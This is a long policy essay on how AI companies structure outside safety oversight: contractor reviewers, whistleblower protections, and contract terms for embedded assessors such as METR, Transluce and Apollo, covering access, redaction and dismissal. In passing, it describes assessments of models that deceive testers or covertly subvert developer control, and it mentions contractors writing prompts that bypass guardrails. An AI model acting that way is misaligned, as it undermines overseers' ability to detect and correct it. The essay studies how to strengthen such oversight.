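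Near-shore teams often have the narrowest access of anyone doing oversight. They may see one conversation at a time, without knowing how the filter selected it or what happened to the others. They can then judge whether that conversation is dangerous, but they can't tell if the filter has stopped catching a category of dangerous conversations.

Time differences slow enquiries down. When an engineer in San Francisco starts work at 9 a.m., it is 6 p.m. in Kraków, so an analyst there who sends a question in the morning reads the answer the next day. Five rounds of questions take a week, while colleagues in the same office could finish them in an afternoon. If the company releases the model on Thursday, the enquiry may end too late to affect the release. A team in Mexico City, one or two hours ahead of San Francisco, would face much shorter delays.

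Reviewers can also be too far from their own supervisors. In *The Impact of National Office Governance on Audit Quality*, Choudhary found that audit offices closer to their firm's national office had clients with fewer restatements. Closeness included frequent direct flights, which an office doesn't control, so other differences between offices are less likely to explain the result. Restatements are also a better measure of audit quality than accruals. The likely explanation is that the national office can supervise nearby offices more closely and pass on more knowledge. For a near-shore team, this is a reason to pay for regular travel in both directions and to put an experienced reviewer on site.

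### When the reviewed team writes the instructions

Short and colleagues also compared inspections paid for by the factory or its agent with inspections paid for by the buyer of its goods. Inspectors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory's side paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. The buyer nearly always decided which factories to inspect and who would pay, and the same inspection company did all the work. This comparison comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of payment, though nobody assigned the payer at random. The effect was modest, perhaps because factories that paid usually had no say in who inspected them.

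The development team in San Francisco has much more control than these factories did. It buys the analysts' hours, can stop buying them, and decides what counts as a problem. Suppose it asks the analysts to try to get a model to plan a cyberattack, and tells them to record a failure only if the model completes every step. In 40 of 200 attempts, the model completes nine of the ten steps, but it never completes all ten. Every analyst follows the instructions honestly, and the summary shows no failures.

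Even an honest analyst cannot correct results that the scoring instructions have already determined, so someone outside the development team has to approve the scoring rules. The form should also let analysts flag a result that seems dangerous but doesn't meet the definition, and someone other than the developers should read those flags.

Familiarity is probably a smaller problem for near-shore staff than for on-site assessors. In the factory study, teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before reported 4% fewer violations. An analyst abroad may do the same job for years without making friends at headquarters. Choi and colleagues cite Chinese studies in which local auditors did worse work than distant ones, apparently because local governments often controlled both the auditor and the client. Distance may also help in AI, where evaluators and developers in San Francisco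 often know each other socially. But an analyst with no friends on the development team can still depend on it for future work.

### Contracts that end without explanation

How contractors lose their jobs can affect whether they speak up. The cases below show how little protection jobs in AI rating, data labeling and content moderation can offer, but not whether safety reviews by contractors are good or bad.

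In August 2025, more than 200 contract workers who rated and improved Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, according to Goreja's report on a WIRED investigation. Most of them worked through GlobalLogic. One rater, Andrew Lauzon, asked why and heard only that there was a "ramp-down on the project". Some workers believed the company was punishing them for complaining about pay and conditions. Others thought they had been training their replacement, because internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was building an AI system to do the rating.

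Any of these explanations could be true. According to Fortune (2025), a union had already filed a complaint with the US labour board that February, alleging that GlobalLogic had illegally stopped raters from discussing pay and had dismissed one for starting such conversations. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and responsible for working conditions. So a rater who wanted to challenge the decision would have had to take it up with a vendor whose work depended on Google's orders.

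GlobalLogic paid its own super raters $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors reportedly earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Each layer of subcontracting also puts another company, with its own client to please, between the analyst and the people who can act on a finding.

In February 2026, workers at Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, Kenya, told Swedish newspapers that they had to label intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract, and Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* (2026) reports that Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, without specifying which. Sama replied that nobody had told it of any failure. The co-founder of an African tech workers' group called the decision retaliation, and Meta had not answered the allegation.

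The timing fits retaliation, but Meta was also cutting its use of contractors elsewhere. Covalen, an Irish outsourcing firm that moderates content and trains AI for Meta, announced 300 redundancies in late 2025 and put about 700 Dublin jobs at risk in April 2026. Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) attributes the cuts to Meta's plan to rely less on outside suppliers for moderation. Meta's motive at Sama hardly matters to analysts elsewhere, who can see that more than a thousand jobs disappeared after people spoke out.

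The Next Web reports that the workers in Nairobi also had no way to flag footage they thought had been recorded without consent, and couldn't refuse the work without risking their jobs. They took the problem to journalists, but Meta might have caught it earlier if the workers had been able to report it internally.

Covalen is the closest of these cases to safety testing. Its workers checked AI output for illegal content and wrote prompts meant to bypass safety guardrails, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta contractors at Dublin AI labeling firm Covalen protest layoffs* (2026), a newsletter summary. Many would get no severance pay because they had worked there for less than two years. The Journal reported that staff demanded to know what compensation Covalen receives when Meta cuts a contract. The question is useful to anyone drafting such a contract, because a cancellation fee paid to the vendor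 does not help an analyst who has to decide whether to report a fault.

Employing staff through a subsidiary instead of a vendor doesn't solve the problem. Eurofound (2026) lists about 300 planned job cuts at TikTok's own Dublin office, most of them in trust and safety. Subsidiary staff may have better severance and a better chance of moving to another job in the group, but a distant manager can still close the office.

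Colleagues might discourage an analyst from reporting a fault because the whole team could lose income if the client ends the contract. A union organiser told The Journal that AI workers at Irish outsourcing firms earn about €32,000 a year on average. Suppose a team of 20 earns that much, and each member would need six months to find a similar job. Losing the contract would cost each person €16,000, or €320,000 for the whole team. If a critical report has a 10% chance of ending the contract, its expected cost to the team is €32,000. The analyst who writes it bears €1,600 of this, and the other 19 bear the remaining €30,400.

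### Legal protection for contractors

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It bars AI companies from retaliating against "covered employees" who report certain dangers. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

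SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research organisation, calls this a particularly strong limitation because AI companies often use contractors to test models by attacking them and to run safety evaluations. Organisations that provide evaluations aren't protected either, even when they help a government investigation. Some other states have broader protections, and New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors.

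A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee. In a related dispute, the US labour board ruled in April 2026 that Google was a joint employer of staff at Accenture Flex and ordered it to bargain with their union (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling*). The ruling concerns union bargaining, so it won't bring Accenture's staff under SB 53 even if it survives Google's appeal.

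The argument is even harder to make for the team in Poland, because California's labour code only covers people whose employment contracts fall under Californian law. Staff at a vendor in California are in a better position, because the state's general whistleblower law stops employers from punishing staff who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that SB 53 leaves that law in place. The law should therefore stop the vendor from punishing its staff, but it is much less clear that it would stop the AI company from dropping the vendor.

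SB 53 also bans contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). The ban doesn't mention contractors, so a strict confidentiality agreement could still deter a vendor's analyst from reporting. The penalties are also small. According to LawAI, the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, although an employee who wins in court can also get damages.

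European Union law covers more people. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 expressly includes anyone working under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, as well as the self-employed. It treats early cancellation of a service contract as a possible form of retaliation. According to LawAI, it also protects family members, which SB 53 does not. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of violations of the act.

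The Polish team would therefore have considerable protection if it reported a breach of the AI Act. It would have less if it reported a danger that broke no rule, because the directive mainly covers breaches of EU law. If its contract simply expired, the team might also struggle to show that a report was the reason. A team in Serbia or Morocco couldn't count on the directive at all. The choice of country affects how safely analysts can speak, and a company that compares only wages will overlook this.

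Companies can close part of the gap themselves. SB 53 requires large AI developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees and to tell the board about the reports every quarter. A developer could open the same channel to every vendor's staff at little cost. It could also promise in the vendor's contract not to cancel or shrink an order because of a report, and give analysts the right to enforce that promise themselves.

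### The same 20 people under two managers

Suppose the AI company employs 20 near-shore analysts through a vendor for $60,000 each, or $1.2 million a year. Together they work 800 hours a week. The company can have either the development team or the board's risk committee manage them. A committee that meets a few times a year can't run a team day to day, so it appoints a senior manager at headquarters who reports to it and has no role in building models.

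| Term | Managed by the development team | Managed for the risk committee |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the work | The developers order all 800 hours | The committee approves a plan for 640 hours, and the analysts choose how to spend the other 160 |
| Instructions and scoring | The developers write them | The committee's manager approves them after hearing from the developers |
| Access | One conversation or test at a time | Read access to the logs, earlier test results and incident reports for the systems under review |
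| Reports | To the engineer who ordered the work | To the manager and the developers at the same time, with a direct line to the committee |
| Replies | At the engineer's discretion | The developers must answer serious findings in writing within ten working days |
| Renewal | Monthly, by the developers | Every two years, by the committee, with six months' notice |
| Dismissal of one analyst | The developers can ask the vendor to remove anyone | Only for misconduct or poor work, with written reasons and a review by the committee's manager |
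| Severance | The legal minimum | Six months' pay, which goes to the analysts |

An analyst might notice that the queue no longer contains any conversations about pathogens. If the analyst works under the development team, they mention it to a supervisor at the vendor, who asks the engineer responsible for the filter. The engineer replies the next day that the filter is out of scope. The analyst has no access to the filter's logs and no hours to spend on the question, so the matter ends there.

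Under the risk committee, the analyst uses some of the team's own hours to check the logs and finds that an update six days earlier switched off one category. The analyst reports this to the engineer and the committee's manager at the same time. If the engineer calls it unimportant, the manager can compare the two accounts and take the matter to someone who can delay a release.

Assume the second arrangement costs an extra $500,000 a year: $300,000 for the manager, $120,000 for travel and $80,000 for training. Suppose also that the systems under review contain 100 serious faults. Under the development team, the analysts find half of the faults and report half of those they find, and the company fixes 40% of those reported. Under the committee, wider access and better training raise the discovery rate to 60%, job security raises the reporting rate to 80%, and the direct line raises the fix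 rate to 70%.

| Result in a year | Development team | Risk committee |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 50 | 60 |
| Faults reported | 25 | 48 |
| Faults fixed | 10 | 34 |
| Cost | $1.2 million | $1.7 million |
| Cost per fault fixed | $120,000 | $50,000 |

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for AI safety reviewers. But the committee's arrangement could pay for itself without every improvement. If the reporting rate alone rose, from 50% to 80%, the company would fix 16 faults at about $106,000 each, still less per fault than under the development team. If only discovery improved, it would fix 12 at about $142,000 each, and the extra money would be wasted. Training and access are therefore poor value if the analysts remain afraid to report what they find.

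The protected terms have drawbacks. A company that has promised two years of work can't quickly replace a weak team or one whose skills have become outdated, and AI can already do some of the simpler grading. Protection also shouldn't extend to people who fake their work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors who train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the training. A company needs to be able to act in such cases, but it should show its evidence to somebody outside the team under review.

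Developers may also become less open with analysts who report to the board. The developers will still need people to label data and run routine tests, and the company should buy that help under a separate contract, with different staff. Otherwise, the developers will fill the analysts' week with urgent requests, starting with the 160 hours that the analysts control.

The 20 analysts remain an internal check even under the committee, because the vendor still depends on the AI company for business and the committee's manager works for that company.

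## Writing the contract: access, publication and dismissal

An independent organisation has more freedom than a vendor's analysts, but it still needs the AI company to agree to its terms. In autumn 2026, METR, Transluce and Apollo Research published many of their terms with Anthropic and OpenAI, which show how individual clauses can protect or undermine an assessor's ability to challenge the company.

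The agreements followed several promises. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. According to the wording Gyges quotes, the evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both training and finished models. On 12 September, Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much weaker, because a company can work with an evaluator while showing it very little.

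The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September tried to pin these promises down. Its signatories, more than 100 of them, set five minimum conditions:

1. Assessors are independent, keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.
2. The company admits several assessors with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. Assessors can publish their findings and evidence and speak to the board directly. The company can redact only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and has limited time to do it.
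4. Assessors have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
5. Assessors get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The letter cites the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of terms that companies could adopt.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
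|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, ongoing under Amodei's pledge | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| Payment | None, but free tokens | None, but free computing | Apollo's general policy is to charge market fees |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | How well OpenAI's own tests detect misbehaviour such as deception | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
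| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | A handful of models and selected records, with OpenAI deciding on further requests | Selected models and records, though the two sides dispute how many |
| Employees | About 15 interviews for the November report | No interviews among the published terms | Pre-approved employees, and others once OpenAI knows |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
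| Redaction | Any non-public information in the November report | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Scope and staff

Scope matters most, because an assessor with excellent access to the wrong records still cannot test the important claims. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research would assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to work against its developers' control. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to "selected" models, training records and monitoring systems.

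Less than three weeks later, the two sides were arguing in public about what that meant. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen also objected to an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks were ongoing.

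Both accounts could fit the published wording. "Selected" could mean one model or twenty, and an agreement to start with a first stage leaves open when the second begins. But if Meinke is right, Apollo can test at most part of the first claim. Records from one part of one model's training cannot show what models did after OpenAI's employees started using them. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, similarly concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims.

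A better contract would list the models and records in an annex, each next to the claim it will be used to test. If the company later withheld one of them, the assessor would report the corresponding claim as untested. The company should also set dates for any later stages.

OpenAI's plan for METR divides the decision more sensibly. OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) for METR to examine. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. A problem in a smaller run would still be out of scope.

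Exclusions can also limit what the public learns about an incident. METR's team worked at OpenAI for six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and response. METR disclosed these limits, but readers could not learn from the report whether OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings. A contract could let assessors follow evidence outside the agreed dates if they explain in writing why it matters.

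The company will also want a say in which staff the overseer sends. OpenAI's right to screen Transluce's staff covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, all of which are good reasons to refuse someone. The contract should make them the only reasons and require the company to put any refusal in writing within a week. A phrase such as "staff acceptable to the company" would let the company reject a researcher for having written a harsh report.

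### What assessors may see

According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), METR's six people at Anthropic can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team. They also have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tying access to that of an existing team is strong wording because the access stays current as the company's systems change. If the risk team starts using a new database in March, METR has a claim to it in March, whereas a list of systems written the previous October would not include it.

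The comparison has to name the right employees, though, because "employee access" could also mean a salesperson's access, which would be nearly useless for judging a training run. The forum's letter specifies senior staff who do comparable risk assessments.

Transluce will have access to a specific list of models and materials. The list covers a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and their raw chains of thought, the text that a model produces while working through a problem. It also covers selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and documents from OpenAI's safety case. Transluce can ask for anything else it needs, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

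Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This should discourage petty refusals, but readers will learn about them only when the work is over. The contract could instead treat a request as approved unless the company refuses within two working days and gives a reason. The company would then have to act to block a request, which matters in a six-week assessment that runs over Christmas and the New Year.

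Extra people do not make up for narrow access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic between August and October took about 28 person-weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Apollo's six people could put in about 100 person-weeks over four months, nearly four times as much. If Meinke's description of Apollo's access holds, they may still learn less because they will see less.

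Companies are right to worry about leaks, particularly since METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR (2026) describes a system of six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, that limits which of its staff can see which information. A company can reasonably insist on such a system, require assessors to use company laptops, and bar them from moving straight to a competitor's project. These measures control where the information goes, so the company can show assessors more of it.

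### Whom they may speak to

Apollo's rules on conversations are more restrictive than its rules on documents. NPR reports that if anyone at OpenAI other than certain pre-approved employees contacts the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer without that approval therefore can't tell Apollo that a monitor was off for a week without the company knowing they are talking.

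Few people would risk speaking to an assessor soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Korbak and co-authors wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and they asked for clear procedures on working with outsiders. The clearest procedure would let any employee speak privately to any embedded assessor, provided the assessor keeps the information confidential, and would bar managers from asking who had spoken to one.

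Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Some checking is reasonable, because engineers misremember things and one person's complaint over lunch is poor evidence for a public accusation. But OpenAI controls both ways of confirming the story. If the engineer is right about the monitor, OpenAI can still decline to attest and refuse a request for the logs that would prove it. Readers would then know that OpenAI withheld an attestation about something, but not that a monitor had failed.

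A fairer clause would let the assessor publish an employee's account anonymously, label it unconfirmed and print the company's reply beside it. The company could still ask for redactions on the same grounds as for any other evidence.

Informal contact matters because assessors learn from interviews only what they think to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Von Arx also said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read its internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and can request statements about what they have learned informally.

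Slack also contains legal advice, customers' problems and personal matters, so giving outsiders access to all of it would be hard to defend. Access limited to the channels where staff discuss training, monitoring and incidents would be much easier to defend.

### Who edits the report

A company can control a report by vetoing it, demanding changes or removing evidence. Anthropic had veto power until recently. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication or redact anything. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

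A company's veto over publication can do harm even when it isn't used, because an assessor who knows about it may leave out a criticism that could get the whole report blocked. When a company does block a review, the public never hears about it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that, under the arrangement announced in October, Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its conclusions. This is an improvement, and an honest company gives up little by agreeing to it.

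Some mild-sounding phrases give the company a veto. If the text must be "mutually agreed", for example, the company can block it by never agreeing. The contract should instead give the company a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to correct errors and request redactions. The assessor publishes if the company misses that deadline, and the company can write a reply if it disagrees with a conclusion.

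Transluce has editorial control of its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is probably the most damaging clause in its agreement. Some of the most serious risks arise inside the company before a model is released, as Apollo Research argues, and Transluce will have access to at least one internal model. If that model deceives the people testing it, Transluce will not be able to tell the public.

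OpenAI has an understandable reason for the clause, since competitors could use results about an unreleased model to learn what it can do and when to expect it. Delaying publication would address most of that concern. The contract could let Transluce publish when OpenAI releases the model or after six months, whichever comes first. It could also let Transluce report a serious safety failure sooner, as long as the report left out figures on the model's abilities.

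### Redaction in METR's report on Anthropic

METR had deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic had a broad right to redact the report. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup was due to AI. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

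They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

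Counting redactions is a poor way to compare companies, because an assessor who sees more will usually have more to leave out. The older review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, was published without redactions, while the newer one had most of its best evidence redacted. This does not show that the old terms were better, since Jurkovic and colleagues based the older review on Anthropic's Risk Report alone and had few secrets to reveal.

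Anthropic's reason is also fair, because publishing a training detail that helped a rival move faster could increase the danger METR was there to measure. The same redaction would also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader can't tell which motive mattered more. The forum's letter might not have prevented the redaction, because it lists both intellectual property and public safety as acceptable grounds. But it would have required a *critical* interest for each deletion, whereas Anthropic only had to point out that something was non-public.

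### What a reader can still verify

Readers of METR's report can check that the assessment took place, who did it and on what terms. They can also read its conclusions and see which kinds of evidence are missing. But they cannot check the headcount data or the interviews, or judge whether the missing evidence supports an estimate of 2 more than an estimate of 1.3.

That last gap is serious here because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure about it. When experts could reasonably interpret evidence in different ways, a reader relying on the assessor's summary has to trust the assessor's judgement as well as its honesty.

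Press reports can leave out even more qualifications. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the summary of an Associated Press story put Anthropic's development at around twice as fast as a year earlier, without METR's restriction to well-specified tasks or its wide range of uncertainty.

The redacted report still showed the public how Anthropic's private account of its research speedup differed from its published one. In August, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.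 METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it was worded more confidently than the private analysis behind it. Outsiders could not have discovered this without access. Anthropic also let METR publish the comparison, which is some evidence that it did not use redaction to hide embarrassing findings.

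METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers can't settle the disagreement from the public text, but they can at least ask Anthropic about it.

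Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science is too young for anyone to "verify" a company's safety claims the way an accountant checks a balance. Assessors should therefore publish as much evidence as they can, not just their verdicts, so that outside scientists can form their own views. Published evidence also lets people judge the assessors, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

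Suppose, for illustration, that half of all company safety claims are true. A strict assessor endorses 95% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, while a lenient assessor endorses the same share of true claims but 60% of the false ones. A claim endorsed by the strict assessor then has a 90% chance of being true, compared with 61% for one endorsed by the lenient assessor. A reader who sees only the endorsement, and thinks the assessor is equally likely to be either kind, should put the chance at 73%. Seeing the evidence would help the reader work out which kind of assessor wrote the report.

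Cotra's argument also suggests how to write a better redaction clause. Companies learn about each other's safeguards mainly through public documents, so everyone should want competitors to have some of the details that would help them. A contract can let the company remove information that would help others build more capable models, but not information about how its safeguards work or fail, unless attackers could use it.

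If an exact figure is sensitive, the assessor could publish a range. Commercial secrets in AI go out of date quickly, so redactions could also expire after a year unless the company justifies keeping them.

Every contract should include the right to describe redactions. METR used this right in its spring report on four companies, stating that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. METR has been able to report both the presence and the absence of important redactions, so readers have reason to take either statement seriously.

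### Disputes and the board

A right to access or publication gives an outside evaluator little protection if the managers under examination also settle every dispute over that right. Transluce takes a disagreement first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't resolve it, Transluce can raise its concerns directly with the committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

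This is the best part of the agreement, because at least some people with authority over OpenAI will read about the internal-only models. It also makes a dishonest redaction riskier, since the committee can compare the two versions, and it gives an outsider some of the standing that effective challenge requires.

The escalation route may be too slow for a six-week pilot. If the contact, the executives and the committee each took five working days to answer, the dispute would take half of the pilot's 30 working days. A contract for a short assessment should let the assessor go straight to the board committee after two or three days, and should extend the assessment by the length of any delay the company caused.

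The published terms also do not require the committee to do anything with what it receives. A stronger clause would require it to answer each serious finding in writing within a month and let the assessor publish whether it had done so. The two sides could settle disputes about redaction by naming an outside expert at the start, with clearance to read the disputed passages, and agreeing to accept that person's decision.

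### Who can end the work

The three assessors' announcements focus on access and publication, but those terms matter less if the company can stop the assessment. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and the same objection applies to the assessors at OpenAI.

METR's spring exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had an extreme version of this problem. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an online summary of the report, any company could have left at any point without outsiders finding out, because METR would have treated it as never having taken part. This offer may have helped persuade cautious companies to join a first attempt, but it means readers of the report cannot know whether a fifth company joined, disliked its private results and left. The companies had approved the facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve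 the final text.

Financial regulators have long dealt with silent departures. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires a listed company to announce within four business days that its auditor has resigned or been dismissed. The company must also disclose recent disagreements with the auditor, and the auditor states in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account. A company can still dismiss a strict auditor, but investors will notice and can ask why.

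An AI company could accept the same limit on dismissal by contract. A clause that lets either side terminate "for convenience" on 30 days' notice defeats the purpose of an assessment, because the company can dismiss the assessor without giving a reason. A contract that protects the assessor would run for a fixed term and let the company end it early only for a serious breach, such as leaking secrets. An outside body would decide whether such a breach had occurred. In an emergency, the company could suspend one person's access immediately, but the rest of the team would continue working.

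If the work ended early, the assessor would keep the right to publish what it had found, under the normal redaction rules. The company would pay any fees due for the whole term and would promise not to sue over conclusions reached in good faith. That promise should also cover employees who helped the assessor.

### OpenAI's pilot and Altman's promise

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said, even before the argument over scope, that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept its commitment under the White House accord, but notes that it cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

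The criticism is justified. Ordinary employees don't need approval for each colleague they talk to, and Altman gave no hint of such limits. Von Arx and Nightingale have none of the four assessment contracts to protect, and the assessors have good reason to avoid annoying OpenAI, so their complaints deserve some weight.

OpenAI says in its defence that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, says that assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Starting with a pilot is reasonable when the company has never done this before and a mistake could expose its models to theft. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI needs to know which employees are talking to Apollo. Security can justify controls on what information leaves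 the company, and commercial secrecy can justify some redactions, but neither is a strong reason to supervise conversations inside the company.

The shortfall also matters for policy. As Faisal notes, OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that companies can host outside assessors instead. That argument gets weaker as the assessors' access narrows.

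METR's arrangement at Anthropic clearly meets the forum's five conditions better than the other two, though none of the three meets them all. The ratings below are judgements based on the published terms.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Mostly met, apart from METR's social ties to AI companies | Mostly met | Partly met, because OpenAI can limit the use of interviews |
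| Several assessors | Partly met, since one of the others, Accenture, sells Claude | Partly met, since the four assessors study mostly different questions | Partly met, for the same reason |
| Transparency and access to the board | Partly met, because Anthropic can redact any non-public information | Partly met, with a full report for the board's committee but nothing public on internal-only models | Partly met, with a right to explain every limit |
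| Protection from retaliation | Weak, because Anthropic can withdraw access | Weak, because OpenAI has yet to settle the terms of a second assessment | Weak, because OpenAI is still deciding how much access to give |
| Access like a senior employee's | Mostly met | Not met | Not met |

AEF-1 helps readers make comparisons like this one. METR has filled in its checklist, and Transluce will use the standard to document its conditions in its final report. Readers can use a checklist published at the end to judge how far to trust the findings, but by then it is too late to change the terms. Transluce and Apollo were right to describe their terms before starting. A company confident in its contract could publish the whole text, except for security details, on the day it signs.

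Assessors also weaken their own position by accepting poor terms individually. On 29 September, Apollo Research wrote that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and seven weeks later it announced a pilot with much less access. This is understandable, because refusing might have meant getting no access and being replaced by a less demanding assessor. But if the few organisations able to do this work all refused the same two or three clauses, such as prior notice of conversations with employees and a ban on reporting about internal models, OpenAI would have nobody comparable to hire instead.

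## Checking whether the challenge is real

An assessor can have every contract term it wants and still approve whatever the company shows it. After a year, two assessors could submit almost identical reports of no serious faults, even if one examined a safe system thoroughly and the other hardly looked. To tell them apart, a board or regulator can record what each assessor finds and what the company does about it, or test the assessors directly. Records cost less, but both the assessor and the company can manipulate them.

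### What to record

| Measure | What to count | How someone could game it | Innocent explanation for a worrying figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious findings per review | Faults that could cause severe harm or undermine a main safety claim, divided by completed reviews | The assessor splits one fault into five or calls minor faults serious | The system is safe, so there is little to find |
| Share of findings that changed a decision | Serious findings that made the company delay a release, restrict a model, add a safeguard or withdraw a claim, divided by all serious findings | The assessor recommends changes that the company had already planned | Another safeguard already covered the problem |
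| Time to repair | Days from the start of the fault until someone outside the responsible team confirms the repair | The company fixes the easy faults and leaves the hard ones out of the average | A proper repair requires retraining the model |
| Requests for access refused | Refusals and unanswered requests, divided by all requests | The assessor stops asking for anything the company might refuse | The requests had little to do with safety |
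| Results just inside a limit | Share of results in a narrow band on the safe side of the limit, compared with another team's results | The assessor stops testing while the result is still acceptable | Models are improving steadily and have reached that range |

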